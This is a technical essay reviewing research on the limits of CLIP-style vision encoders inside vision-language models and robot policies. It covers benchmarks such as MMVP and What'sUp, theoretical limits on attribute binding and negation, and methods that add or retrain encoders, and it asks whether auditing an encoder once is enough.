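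The search misses defects that the reference encoder shares. If DINOv2 also gives two pictures similar vectors, the pair never reaches a human. Because DINOv2 learns to match different crops of one picture, it may well lose some details that vary between crops, such as an object's position in the frame. Details that both encoders lose are particularly important to an auditor, since adding the second encoder to a system would not restore them. Using several unrelated reference encoders, or human judgements on a random sample of pairs, would reduce this problem. A random sample would also let auditors estimate how common such pairs are, which they cannot do from 150 hand-picked examples.

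### Nine patterns and ten encoders

To find what the pairs had in common, Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options and asked for general patterns. It proposed nine. Because GPT-4 worked from the text, the patterns classify the researchers' questions and don't describe CLIP's internal structure.

The team then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test encoders without a language model attached. They reworded some of the MMVP questions as short descriptions and added a few new ones to get 15 pairs for each pattern. An encoder passes a pair if its similarity scores match both pictures to the right descriptions, so random guessing would again score 25%. The test also uses CLIP's text encoder, which may cause some of the failures.

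The table below gives the scores of the ten CLIP-type encoders tested, which come from the OpenAI, SigLIP, DFN, MetaCLIP and EVA families.

| Pattern | What the questions are about | Range over ten encoders | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog or a school bus is facing | 0–27% | 13% |
| Text | Words or symbols in the picture | 7–27% | 15% |
| Positional and relational context | Where things are relative to each other | 7–33% | 19% |
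| Presence of specific features | Whether some element is there at all | 7–27% | 19% |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 7–40% | 23% |
| Structural and physical characteristics | An object's physical form | 13–47% | 30% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photographer stood | 13–53% | 35% |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 20–73% | 53% |
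| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 20–67% | 57% |

The encoders' average scores across the patterns ranged from 19.3% (OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels) to 39.3% (DFN's ViT-H/14 at 224 pixels). Four of the ten encoders scored below chance. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger networks and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state, and that scale alone will not fix the other seven.

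The data partly support this. Higher resolution raised the score of OpenAI's encoder only from 19.3% to 20.0%, and the higher-resolution versions of SigLIP and DFN scored slightly lower than the lower-resolution ones. Larger encoders did not always score higher either. The largest, EVA02 with 5 billion parameters, scored 33.3%, while a SigLIP model less than a fifth of its size scored 37.8%. But these encoders also differ in training data and method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale. The division between the two patterns and the other seven isn't sharp either, since three of the encoders scored 53% on viewpoint, compared with 13% for the OpenAI model at 224 pixels.

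Each pattern has 15 pairs, so a single pair moves a score by 6.7 points. An encoder that passes 3 of 15 pairs scores 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 45%. A score of 33% against 20% is therefore not a good reason to prefer one encoder over another for counting. The averages cover 135 pairs and are much more precise, and the gap between 19.3% and 39.3% is too large to be due to sampling error.

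Tong and colleagues also warn that accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, does not reliably indicate performance on these patterns. They found that the two rise together for encoders below 80% on ImageNet, but not necessarily above that. DFN's higher-resolution encoder has the best ImageNet accuracy of the ten, 84.4%, but does worse on the patterns than the lower-resolution version. Across all ten encoders in their table, the two scores still correlate at about 0.92, so ImageNet accuracy ranks the encoders quite well. But it gives little indication of how severe the weaknesses are, since the higher-resolution DFN encoder passes only 2 of the 15 orientation pairs.

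### Do the VLMs fail where CLIP fails?

The paper's most important result for an audit is that VLMs containing a CLIP encoder tended to do poorly on the same visual patterns as CLIP itself. Tong and colleagues sorted the MMVP questions into nine patterns, scored each VLM on every pattern, and correlated its scores with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which contain a CLIP encoder. The researchers interpret this as evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carry over into the systems built on it.

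Nine points are very few for a correlation. The usual way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With n = 9, the standard error is 0.41 on the Fisher z scale. For r = 0.7, converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.93, which runs from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. LLaVA-1.5's correlation of 0.87 has a narrower interval, from 0.49 to 0.97. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the nine patterns as a random sample of possible patterns, and GPT-4's categories are hardly a random sample.

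CLIP's profile of strengths and weaknesses is too unstable to rely on heavily. Scores on the nine patterns correlate at only about 0.21 between the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. On colour, the 224-pixel version passes 8 of 15 pairs and the 336-pixel version passes 3. CLIP's pattern scores seem unlikely to predict those of a VLM if they barely predict those of the same encoder at another image size.

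Among the closed models, Bard's correlation was 0.79 and Gemini's was 0.72, about the same as InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4V's was only 0.31. Tong and colleagues suggest that some closed models suffer from CLIP's limitations too. That may be right, but the correlations would fit equally well if questions about orientation or small text were harder than questions about colour for almost any system. The two benchmarks also share many pictures, so a few unusually awkward photographs would lower both scores. A VLM known to have an unrelated encoder would have been a useful control. If its weak patterns had matched CLIP's just as closely, inheritance would not have explained the correlation.

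MMVP is good evidence that VLMs of 2023 failed at basic visual questions and that CLIP's similarity scores fail on many of the same pictures. It is much weaker evidence that CLIP's failures cause the VLMs' failures. Changing the encoder and measuring the effect is a better test. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features with CLIP's, LLaVA's scores on MMVP rose.

### What one similarity score can hold

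A benchmark can show that existing encoders fail at something, but not that every possible encoder would. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, tried to prove the stronger claim for CLIP's way of scoring a picture against a caption, the cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1. The researchers assumed perfect encoders that could place every vector wherever they liked, and asked whether any arrangement could satisfy four conditions:

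1. A picture is closer to the names of the objects in it than to the names of other objects, and pictures of the same object stay closer together than pictures of different objects.
2. The arrangement respects which attribute belongs to which object (attribute binding).
3. It respects where objects are and how they are placed relative to each other.
4. It respects negation.

They argue that an arrangement that meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others. The argument about binding is the one they give in full. Let x be a car, y a ball, a "red" and b "black", and write **i** for the vector of a picture and **t** for the vector of a text. The first step is to place a picture of both objects. It should be as close as possible to the car and to the ball, and as far as possible from everything else. If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position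 is halfway between the two:

$$\mathbf i(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf i(x)+\mathbf i(y)}{\lVert\mathbf i(x)+\mathbf i(y)\rVert}$$

Next comes colour. A red car has to stay close to other cars, so its vector is the car's vector with a small push towards the word "red":

$$\mathbf i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf i(x)+p\,\mathbf t(a)$$

Here δ is a small number, and the size of the push, p, depends only on the angle between the object and the word. For a colour that is equally typical of cars and balls, p is the same for both. The same holds for "black", with a push of size q. Putting the red car and the black ball into one picture then gives, up to a scaling factor,

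$$\mathbf i(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf i(x)+\mathbf i(y)\big)+p\,\mathbf t(a)+q\,\mathbf t(b)$$

A black car with a red ball gives the same sum as a red car with a black ball, because the sum doesn't depend on which colour goes with which object. The two pictures therefore get identical vectors, and by the data processing inequality, nothing computed from those vectors can distinguish the pictures.

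For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues consider three pictures. The first has an object in the same location as the second and the same relationship between objects as the third, so its vector should be close to both of theirs. They show that increasing its similarity to one reduces its similarity to the other. For negation, they show that if "not a cat" must be as far as possible from "cat", its vector has to be the exact opposite of the vector for "cat". The same is true of "not a dog" and "dog". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are no closer than "cat" and "dog". They should be much closer, since both phrases are true of nearly everything.

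The binding argument depends on its first step, which places each picture at the single best position. Condition 1 requires only that a picture be *closer* to the objects it contains, and a whole region of positions would satisfy that. Because the conditions are strict inequalities, in an arrangement with a finite number of pictures, one could shift the vector for the red car and black ball very slightly without breaking any of them, and the two pictures would then have different vectors. The proof therefore shows only that an encoder loses binding if it represents a scene by adding up its parts.

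*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, August 2026) mathematically analyses any pair of encoders whose outputs are compared only through a single similarity score. It requires each picture to be closer to the objects it contains than to those it doesn't, and to match its own caption better than any other by a fixed margin, including the caption with the colours swapped. The paper shows that vectors of N numbers can meet both requirements for scenes of up to N/2 objects, which is 256 objects for the smaller CLIP models, where N is 512. Any proof that such encoders cannot bind attributes to objects therefore needs an extra assumption.

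Lo proves three results of that conditional kind, and the one about training goes furthest towards explaining why CLIP fails. He uses a simplified version of CLIP's objective, in which each picture comes with its own caption and one wrong caption. Let π be the probability that the wrong caption is the right one with its attributes swapped, and π′ the probability that a caption from elsewhere happens to contain the same words. The most that an encoder can gain by learning which attribute goes with which object is then

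$$(\pi+\pi')\ln 2$$

plus a term that becomes negligible when unrelated captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 were of either kind, the gain would be about 0.00007, against a loss of 0.69 for pure guessing. On the web such captions are extremely rare, so CLIP's training gives almost no reward for representing who is wearing the red hat.

The second result is about paraphrases. An encoder should give "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue dog and a red car" nearly the same vector because they mean the same thing, but it should separate both from "a blue car and a red dog", which uses the same words with the colors swapped. Lo proves that the closer an encoder keeps two swapped captions to a neutral list of their words, the less it can separate them, and he derives the exact ceiling. The text encoders of 18 released models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, separate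 swapped captions by only 25% to 35% of what the ceiling allows, so this geometric limit isn't what holds them back at present. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, came closest to the ceiling.

The third result would remain even after better training, but only for encoders that build a description by repeatedly combining vectors for its parts. Each level of nesting, as in "the man beside the woman holding a red cup", shrinks the difference that a swap makes, halving it if every level combines two parts. In simulations with 512 numbers per vector, the difference stayed above Lo's chosen noise threshold for only two levels.

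All of these results concern a single similarity score between two vectors. They apply directly to an image search engine that ranks pictures by CLIP score, so a search for "not a yellow coat" may return yellow coats. The results do not cover patch tokens, so they do not limit a VLM such as LLaVA-1.5, which uses those tokens and never computes the score.

Kang and colleagues' remedy relies on this difference. They keep CLIP frozen, compare every patch token with every token of the caption, and arrange the similarities in a grid. They then train a small network with two convolutional layers on about 20,000 examples to score the grid. On a colour-binding test built from the Natural Colors Dataset, where chance is 50%, accuracy rose from 63.1% with the ordinary CLIP score to 95.7%. On CLEVR-bind, a harder binding test where chance is 25%, it rose from 20.2% to 39.9%, and on a negation test with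 the same chance level, from 41.5% to 48.6%. Because CLIP was frozen, its tokens must already have held much of the information about colours.

### The position in 2026

Encoders have improved since CLIP. When Yang and colleagues ranked their 210 small VLMs, the top six all used a SigLIP 2 encoder, and the best system with OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14 came 25th. Some newer encoders also address a likely cause of the old weaknesses. *TIPSv2* (2026) describes an encoder trained to align text with individual patches, whereas CLIP's training aligns text only with the whole picture. The TIPSv2 encoder generally beats other recent encoders on tests such as outlining objects, estimating depth and retrieving pictures.

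A higher benchmark average does not show that an encoder no longer fails on the nine patterns. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a SigLIP 2 encoder at 224 pixels averaged 53.1 over eleven benchmarks, against 49.8 for CLIP with the same image size and language model. SigLIP 2 scored about ten points higher on COCO, but only 0.2 higher on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, and 0.4 lower on MMBench, a broad perception test. A builder whose system must tell left from right would still have to test the encoder for that ability.

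Newer VLMs also have trouble with pictures that have only changed in shape or position. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, altered pictures in 133 ways and tested nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Severe darkening lowered MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild glass-like blur that people barely notice lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 other distortions did at their most severe. The paper describes the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Some of the drop from flipping may be an artefact, because the test kept the original answers, and a question about what is at the top of the picture has a different answer once the picture is upside down. The result also points to a different defect from the one in MMVP, because an encoder that could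 not register orientation would give the same output for a flipped picture, and its system would do no worse.

The strongest systems now answer most easy questions correctly but still make mistakes in visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find simple, some in text and some with pictures. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason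 for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text.

Other recent tests show a similar pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual tasks. It attributes 53% of them to errors about plainly visible things, such as size or the way something faces, and only 5% to errors of abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight leading models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, improved the results, but it led outright on only 11 of the 21 abilities tested and trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

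Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would seem absurd to people. The 73% share of visual errors therefore depends on which failures they collected and how many of the prompts involve pictures, as well as on how the models behave. It is not an estimate of how often models misperceive things in ordinary use.

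It also does not show which part of a system is at fault, because "visual perception" is a category of task. When a model miscounts the mugs, the software may have shrunk the picture until the steam disappeared, the encoder may have lost the steam, the connector may have passed it on in a form the language model cannot use, or the language model may have received the detail and still defaulted to a typical answer. The limited benefit of extra reasoning does not identify the cause, because reasoning cannot recover a detail that never reached the language model and may also fail to help when the model does not use a detail it received.

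## When the rest of the system makes up for the encoder

Li and colleagues tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which contains the same frozen encoder, on What'sUp, a set of photographs that differ almost only in where one object is relative to another. On left/right questions, CLIP failed nearly every pair, while LLaVA-1.5 got nearly every pair right. CLIP's output must therefore distinguish a mug on the left of a plate from a mug on the right, because otherwise LLaVA-1.5 would have had to guess.

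### The same weights, two opposite results

Each What'sUp case has four photographs of the same two objects in different positions, such as a dog to the left of, to the right of, on or under a table, and a caption for each photograph. Li and colleagues split each case into two pairs, so that a model has to match two photographs to two opposite captions. For CLIP, they compared the cosine similarities between photographs and captions. For LLaVA-1.5, they asked the model whether the photograph showed what the caption described and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

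On the left/right questions in the first half of the test, CLIP matched 49.0% of single photographs to the correct caption, and both photographs in 1.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. So in about 94% of the pairs, CLIP gave the same caption the higher score for both photographs. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, scored 96.6% on single photographs and 93.2% on pairs. Two other VLMs with that encoder, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V, got 95.1% and 96.1% of the pairs right. The encoder had therefore kept the difference between left and right, even though CLIP's scores are what an encoder that had lost it would produce.

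LLaVA-1.5's language model receives the photograph only through this encoder, and the captions are the same for both photographs in a pair. By the data processing inequality, the encoder's output must therefore contain information that distinguishes left from right. An auditor who relied on CLIP's own scores would have wrongly reported that this concept was missing.

The advantage is smaller on other tests. Li and colleagues turned the questions in MMVP, the benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs, into captions. CLIP then scored 14.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0%. LLaVA-1.5 still failed most of the pairs, and the scores don't show whether the encoder or the rest of the system was responsible.

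### Why CLIP's own score misses it

Li and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5's advantage came from using patch tokens instead of a pooled embedding. They retrained it through both training stages, but gave the language model only the [CLS] token. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary version. Both versions were trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The table gives pair accuracy, where guessing would score 25%.

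| What'sUp questions | CLIP | Released LLaVA-1.5 | Retrained, patch tokens | Retrained, [CLS] only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, first half | 1.9% | 93.2% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| On/under | 23.3% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 8.7% |
| Left/right, second half | 10.8% | 97.1% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Front/behind | 7.8% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 12.7% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns. Without patch tokens, accuracy on the first set of left/right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%, so the detail that LLaVA-1.5 uses is in the patch tokens. The [CLS] token might still carry some of that detail in a form that this language model did not learn to use, but that would make little practical difference to someone building a system of this kind.

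However, patch tokens alone were not enough. Li and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on weighted sums of the patch tokens, and its accuracy on the same pairs rose from 1.9% to 9.7%. Adding each token's position raised it to 22.3%, still below chance. A stronger text encoder, derived from Llama 3, lowered it to 10.7%. More suitable training data did not help either. The original CLIP set-up got only 1.0% of the pairs right after fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5's data, with extra captions that swapped left and right.

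The most revealing experiment turned LLaVA-1.5 into a CLIP-like model that produces one vector per picture and compares it with captions by cosine similarity. The converted model got 95.1% of the pairs right when the prompt included the question about the picture, and none when the prompt was only an instruction to represent the image. A single vector can evidently encode left and right if the model receives the question before it compresses the picture, but CLIP compresses each picture without a question.

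Li and colleagues studied one CLIP encoder and a few benchmarks, and they do not claim that VLMs always outperform the encoders inside them. Their result still corrects the first premise of the argument for auditing once. An examiner can find defects by studying the encoder alone, but has to examine the output that the new system will use. An image search engine that ranks pictures by CLIP score uses the pooled embedding, so CLIP's failure to tell left from right is a real defect there. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer instead.

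Even specifying "the patch tokens" can be too vague, because their number can vary. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 report lists five limits on how many tokens the vision encoders produce per image, from 70 to 1,120. A test at 1,120 tokens would be poor evidence about a system that uses 70.

Robot controllers depend on this choice as much as chatbots do. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) connected 20 encoders to the same design of robot policy, the network that turns camera images into movements. On 12 simulated kitchen tasks, the policy succeeded 32.3% of the time with DINOv2's patch tokens. Averaging those tokens into one vector per camera view and retraining the policy reduced its success rate to 9.9%. With DINOv3, the rate fell from 31.2% to 6.4%.

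### What a language model can rebuild

A language model can also do some of the encoder's work. Self-attention in the encoder lets patches exchange information, so the token for a patch of fur can reflect that the fur belongs to a cat's ear. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) interrupted this exchange to test whether the language model would recover the lost information.

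The researchers used 567 photographs of people and animals, with labels for 2,840 parts such as ears, tails and legs. They converted the language model's internal vectors at the positions of each part's patches into a ranking of words and checked how high the part's name ranked. With no information blocked, the vision-language models scored about 80% or more on a logarithmic scale of rank. The researchers then blocked the part's patches from receiving information from the rest of the picture in the encoder, the language model or both.

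Blocking the exchange only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, because the CLIP encoder had already put most of the context into the tokens. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered them sharply. When the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recovered most of the loss.

This recovery is consistent with the second premise, that later parts cannot supply information missing from the encoder's tokens as a whole. The encoder still produced tokens for the cat's ear and for the rest of the cat, and the language model combined them. An auditor who probed each patch separately would have concluded that the damaged encoder had lost the ear, although a capable language model could still identify it from all the tokens together.

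The language model can make up for a block in only some of the encoder's layers. The larger LLaVA-1.5 lost almost nothing when Takishita and colleagues blocked the exchange in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers. It recovered less when they blocked the last 12, and less again with the last 18, where its scores matched those for a block in all 24. They conclude that the first six layers extract visual features that a language model cannot replace. But their results seem to suggest that the middle layers matter at least as much, since blocking the first six as well made almost no further difference.

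The size of the language model matters too. LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter version and BakLLaVA, which is the same size, fell well short of full recovery even with only the last six layers blocked. A builder who replaces a large language model with a small one may therefore expose an encoder weakness that the larger model had made up for. Because the experiment used artificial damage and a body-part naming task, it does not show that language models overcome CLIP's natural weaknesses. No language model could recover a distinction that is absent from every token.

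### Adding a second encoder

A system that must distinguish more than CLIP's tokens allow needs another source of information about the picture. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues added DINOv2 to LLaVA in two ways, which they call mixtures of features.

The additive mixture replaces each CLIP token with a weighted sum of a CLIP token and a DINOv2 token. With 75% of the weight on DINOv2, the original LLaVA's score on MMVP rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. DINOv2 alone scored lower than this mixture on both tests, with 13.4% and 68.5. CLIP learned from captions, so its features are probably easier for a language model to relate to words.

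The interleaved mixture keeps the CLIP and DINOv2 tokens separate. Each encoder has its own connector, and the language model receives the two kinds of token alternately, in their original spatial order. This raised the original LLaVA's score on MMVP to 16.7% without harming its instruction following, but it doubled the number of picture tokens. For the stronger LLaVA-1.5, the MMVP score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150, while instruction following fell from 84.7 to 82.7. The mixed version also used smaller images, so the encoder was not the only difference between the two versions.

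A higher score after adding DINOv2 doesn't prove that CLIP had lost the detail. Li and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5 by 6% with CLIP alone, using a method that gives the image more weight when the model chooses each word. They describe this gain as on par with the gain from interleaving CLIP and DINOv2 features.

### Training the language model to keep visual detail

Another repair changes what the language model does with the tokens. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary training lets a VLM discard visual detail because the training loss depends only on the words of the answer. For example, training on a caption about people holding a large flag does little to make the model retain the flag's colour or the number of people. The researchers found that in LLaVA-1.5, the language model's internal vectors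 for the picture quickly became less similar to CLIP's features after the early layers.

They added a second term to the loss. Let e<sub>i</sub> be the language model's internal vector for picture token i at layer 16 of 32, y<sub>i</sub> the matching feature from a chosen target encoder, and P a small trained network that converts one kind of vector into the other. Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{text}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(P(e_i),\,y_i\big)$$

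where N is the number of picture tokens and λ sets how much the second term counts. The model is rewarded for keeping internal vectors from which P can reproduce the target's features.

The score on MMVP rose only from 28.2% to 29.3% with CLIP's own features as the target, but reached 33.3% with DINOv2's. On CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, the two targets helped about equally, raising the score from 56.8% to 59.5% and 59.7%. Copying CLIP's features therefore preserves useful detail, but MMVP consists of pairs of pictures to which CLIP gives very similar embeddings. If the targets for two pictures are nearly the same, matching them does little to train the language model to tell the pictures apart. Yoon and colleagues likewise suggest that passing on the encoder's features also passes on its limitations.

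DINOv2 supplies targets only during training. The finished system receives each picture through CLIP alone, so any additional pairs it gets right depend on differences already in CLIP's tokens. In the mixtures, by contrast, DINOv2 adds new information about every picture.

The gain depends on the choice of layer. When the researchers applied the DINOv2 target at seven other layers, five of the resulting models scored below the unmodified one on MMVP. But the approach also worked beyond the original combination, raising MMVP scores by 2.6 to 5.5 points with a larger Vicuna, a different language model and a SigLIP 2 encoder.

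### Encoding crops of the picture

Some details disappear before the encoder processes the picture. Suppose a photograph is 3,360 pixels wide and contains lettering 40 pixels tall. Scaling it to 336 pixels wide leaves the letters 4 pixels tall, less than a third of the height of one patch. If an agent instead crops a 336-pixel square around the lettering and encodes that, the letters stay 40 pixels tall and span nearly three patches.

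Some VLMs do something similar for every picture. The SigLIP 2 system in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses AnyRes, which usually cuts a large picture into tiles and encodes each one separately.

Cropping can restore detail lost through shrinking the image and remove distracting objects. It doesn't help if the encoder doesn't capture a distinction at any size, and it can remove context that the question depends on. For example, a crop that shows only a mug doesn't show which side of the plate the mug is on. The system also has to choose the right region, possibly from a version of the picture in which the detail is invisible. Cropping doesn't change the encoder's weights, so an audit can still apply if the auditor tested crops like those the system will make.

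### Retraining the encoder

Builders can also train the encoder together with the rest of the system. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, examined how this affects information that linear probes could read beforehand. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and converted them to greyscale. They trained one probe to identify the object and another to identify its typical colour, both from the average of the patch tokens.

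The researchers ran the probes on the original encoders, on the retrained copies inside three VLMs, and on the vectors at the picture's positions in each language model. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

| VLM and its original encoder | What the probe names | Original encoder | Retrained encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo (CLIP) | Object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
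| Molmo (CLIP) | Typical colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl (CLIP) | Object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl (CLIP) | Typical colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| PaliGemma (SigLIP) | Object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| PaliGemma (SigLIP) | Typical colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In mPLUG-Owl, accuracy on objects fell from 64.4% to 7.0% after the encoder was retrained, then recovered to 57.5% inside the language model. Most of the recovery happened at the connector. Since the connector and language model receive the picture only through the encoder, the retrained encoder's output must still have carried much of the information, in a form that a linear probe on averaged tokens could not extract. An auditor who ran only that probe on the retrained encoder would have badly underestimated the system. The two language models built on CLIP had learned to use the encoder's changed output,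 while PaliGemma's encoder had hardly changed.

Retraining the encoder improves the finished system to varying degrees. *EmbeddingGemma 2* describes the earlier evidence on freezing encoders in VLMs as mixed. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP's weights on LLaVA-1.5's data, its accuracy in distinguishing left from right did not improve.

The case for retraining is stronger in robot control. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a small robot policy around DINOv2. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, it succeeded 97.0% of the time when they trained the encoder with the rest of the policy, and 77.2% when they froze it. An encoder of the same design, trained with the policy from random weights, reached 78.1%, so the frozen pretrained encoder had no advantage over one trained from scratch. LIBERO's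 tests resemble its training demonstrations, so the experiment does not show which policy would perform better in unfamiliar surroundings.

Liang and colleagues retrained five encoders on two sets of robot tasks, and the success rate rose in all ten cases, by between 1.1 and 26.1 percentage points. On one set, DINOv2 and VGGT-Ω had almost the same success rate when frozen, at 49.4% and 50.0%. After retraining, they reached 51.6% and 76.1%. None of the researchers' measurements of the frozen encoders reliably predicted these gains.

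*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) is more encouraging, because its measure of encoder quality still correlated strongly with success in one simulated environment after retraining. The two findings are compatible, since retraining can help some encoders far more than others while leaving their ranking mostly intact. On the tasks where VGGT-Ω pulled ahead, the five encoders kept their original order.

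Once a builder retrains the encoder, the audit no longer applies to that copy. The fifth premise requires the audited component to be the one in use, and retraining changes the weights. A concept the auditor found may now be harder to read, and a missing one may have appeared. PaliGemma's encoder changed little, but its builders could only have known that by measuring it again. The audit remains valid for the original file and for other systems that keep it frozen.

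### Models without a separate encoder

Gemma 4 12B is the only Gemma 4 model without an encoder. Google's *Gemma 4 12B The Developer Guide* describes the other sizes as having separate, frozen encoders. In the 12B model, the language model takes over the visual processing, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*.

An encoder-free design can deliver more fine detail to the language model. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reconstruct pictures of documents from a VLM's visual tokens, then tried to read five-character codes in the reconstructions. They recovered 42 of 48 codes from Gemma 4's encoder-free tokens and 46 of 48 from those of Fuyu, another encoder-free model. They recovered none from Qwen3-VL, InternVL or LLaVA-1.5, although they could usually locate the code on the page. A failed reconstruction, like a failed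 probe, doesn't prove that the text is missing from the tokens, but these results suggest that the encoders make such detail much harder to extract.

A model with access to more detail may still not use it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that an encoder-free design's MMVP score rose from 50.3% to 60.7% across four training budgets, as computation increased tenfold. These percentages fit 300 questions scored separately and cannot come from 150 pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The model was no better than chance at the smallest budget and still got about four in ten questions wrong at the largest.

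Removing the encoder removes the component an auditor would have examined. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* argues that encoder-free models form an encoder inside the language model. An auditor could probe those layers, but the results would apply only to systems that reuse the same language model with its weights unchanged. An audit of the frozen encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models provides no evidence about the 12B version, which has no encoder.

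## When the encoder holds the information and the system does not use it

The third premise of the argument for auditing once is that later parts will use whatever information the encoder carries. Several research groups have tested this by reading the same encoder both with a simple method of their own and by questioning a VLM that contains it. The VLM usually does worse, often by a wide margin. This failure is under-use, meaning that the encoder's output contains the needed information but the system still answers wrongly.

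### Four encoders on six visual tasks

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each sat inside a VLM of the same design, with Vicuna as the language model. According to the paper, only the connector in these VLMs was trained, so each encoder had the same weights inside the VLM as when the researchers read it directly.

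Three of the six tasks are to choose which of four points in one picture, labelled A to D, corresponds to a marked point in another. The matching point may be on the same part of a similar object, such as the left ear of another cat (semantic correspondence), on a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance), or at the same spot in the same scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching). The other three tasks are to say which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object from the rest.

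For the matching tasks, the direct method compares the encoder's patch vector at the marked point with the vectors at the four candidates and picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. It needs no training. The VLM gets the same problem as a multiple-choice question. Fu and colleagues also gave the VLM each question with a blank picture to measure how well it could do from the text alone. The table shows the results for DINOv2, with the best score from any of the four VLMs.

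| Task | Chance | DINOv2 read directly | VLM with DINOv2 | Same VLM, blank picture | Best of the four VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 28.7% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Depth | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 53.8% |
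| Odd one out | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.8% |

On low-level matching, comparing DINOv2's vectors directly finds the right point in 81.9% of cases, while the VLM that receives DINOv2's output finds it in 17.0%, which is worse than guessing. Depth is the only task on which the VLMs clearly beat chance, and much of that advantage comes from the wording of the questions, which name the two objects, such as a table and a bookcase. The VLM scores 59.7% even with a blank picture, and the actual photograph adds less than six points. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap between the direct method and the VLM ranges from 15 points on semantic correspondence to 45 on low-level matching.

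DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but it never produced the best VLM. Choosing an encoder for these VLMs by its direct scores would have been a mistake on every task except art style, where CLIP led on both measures.

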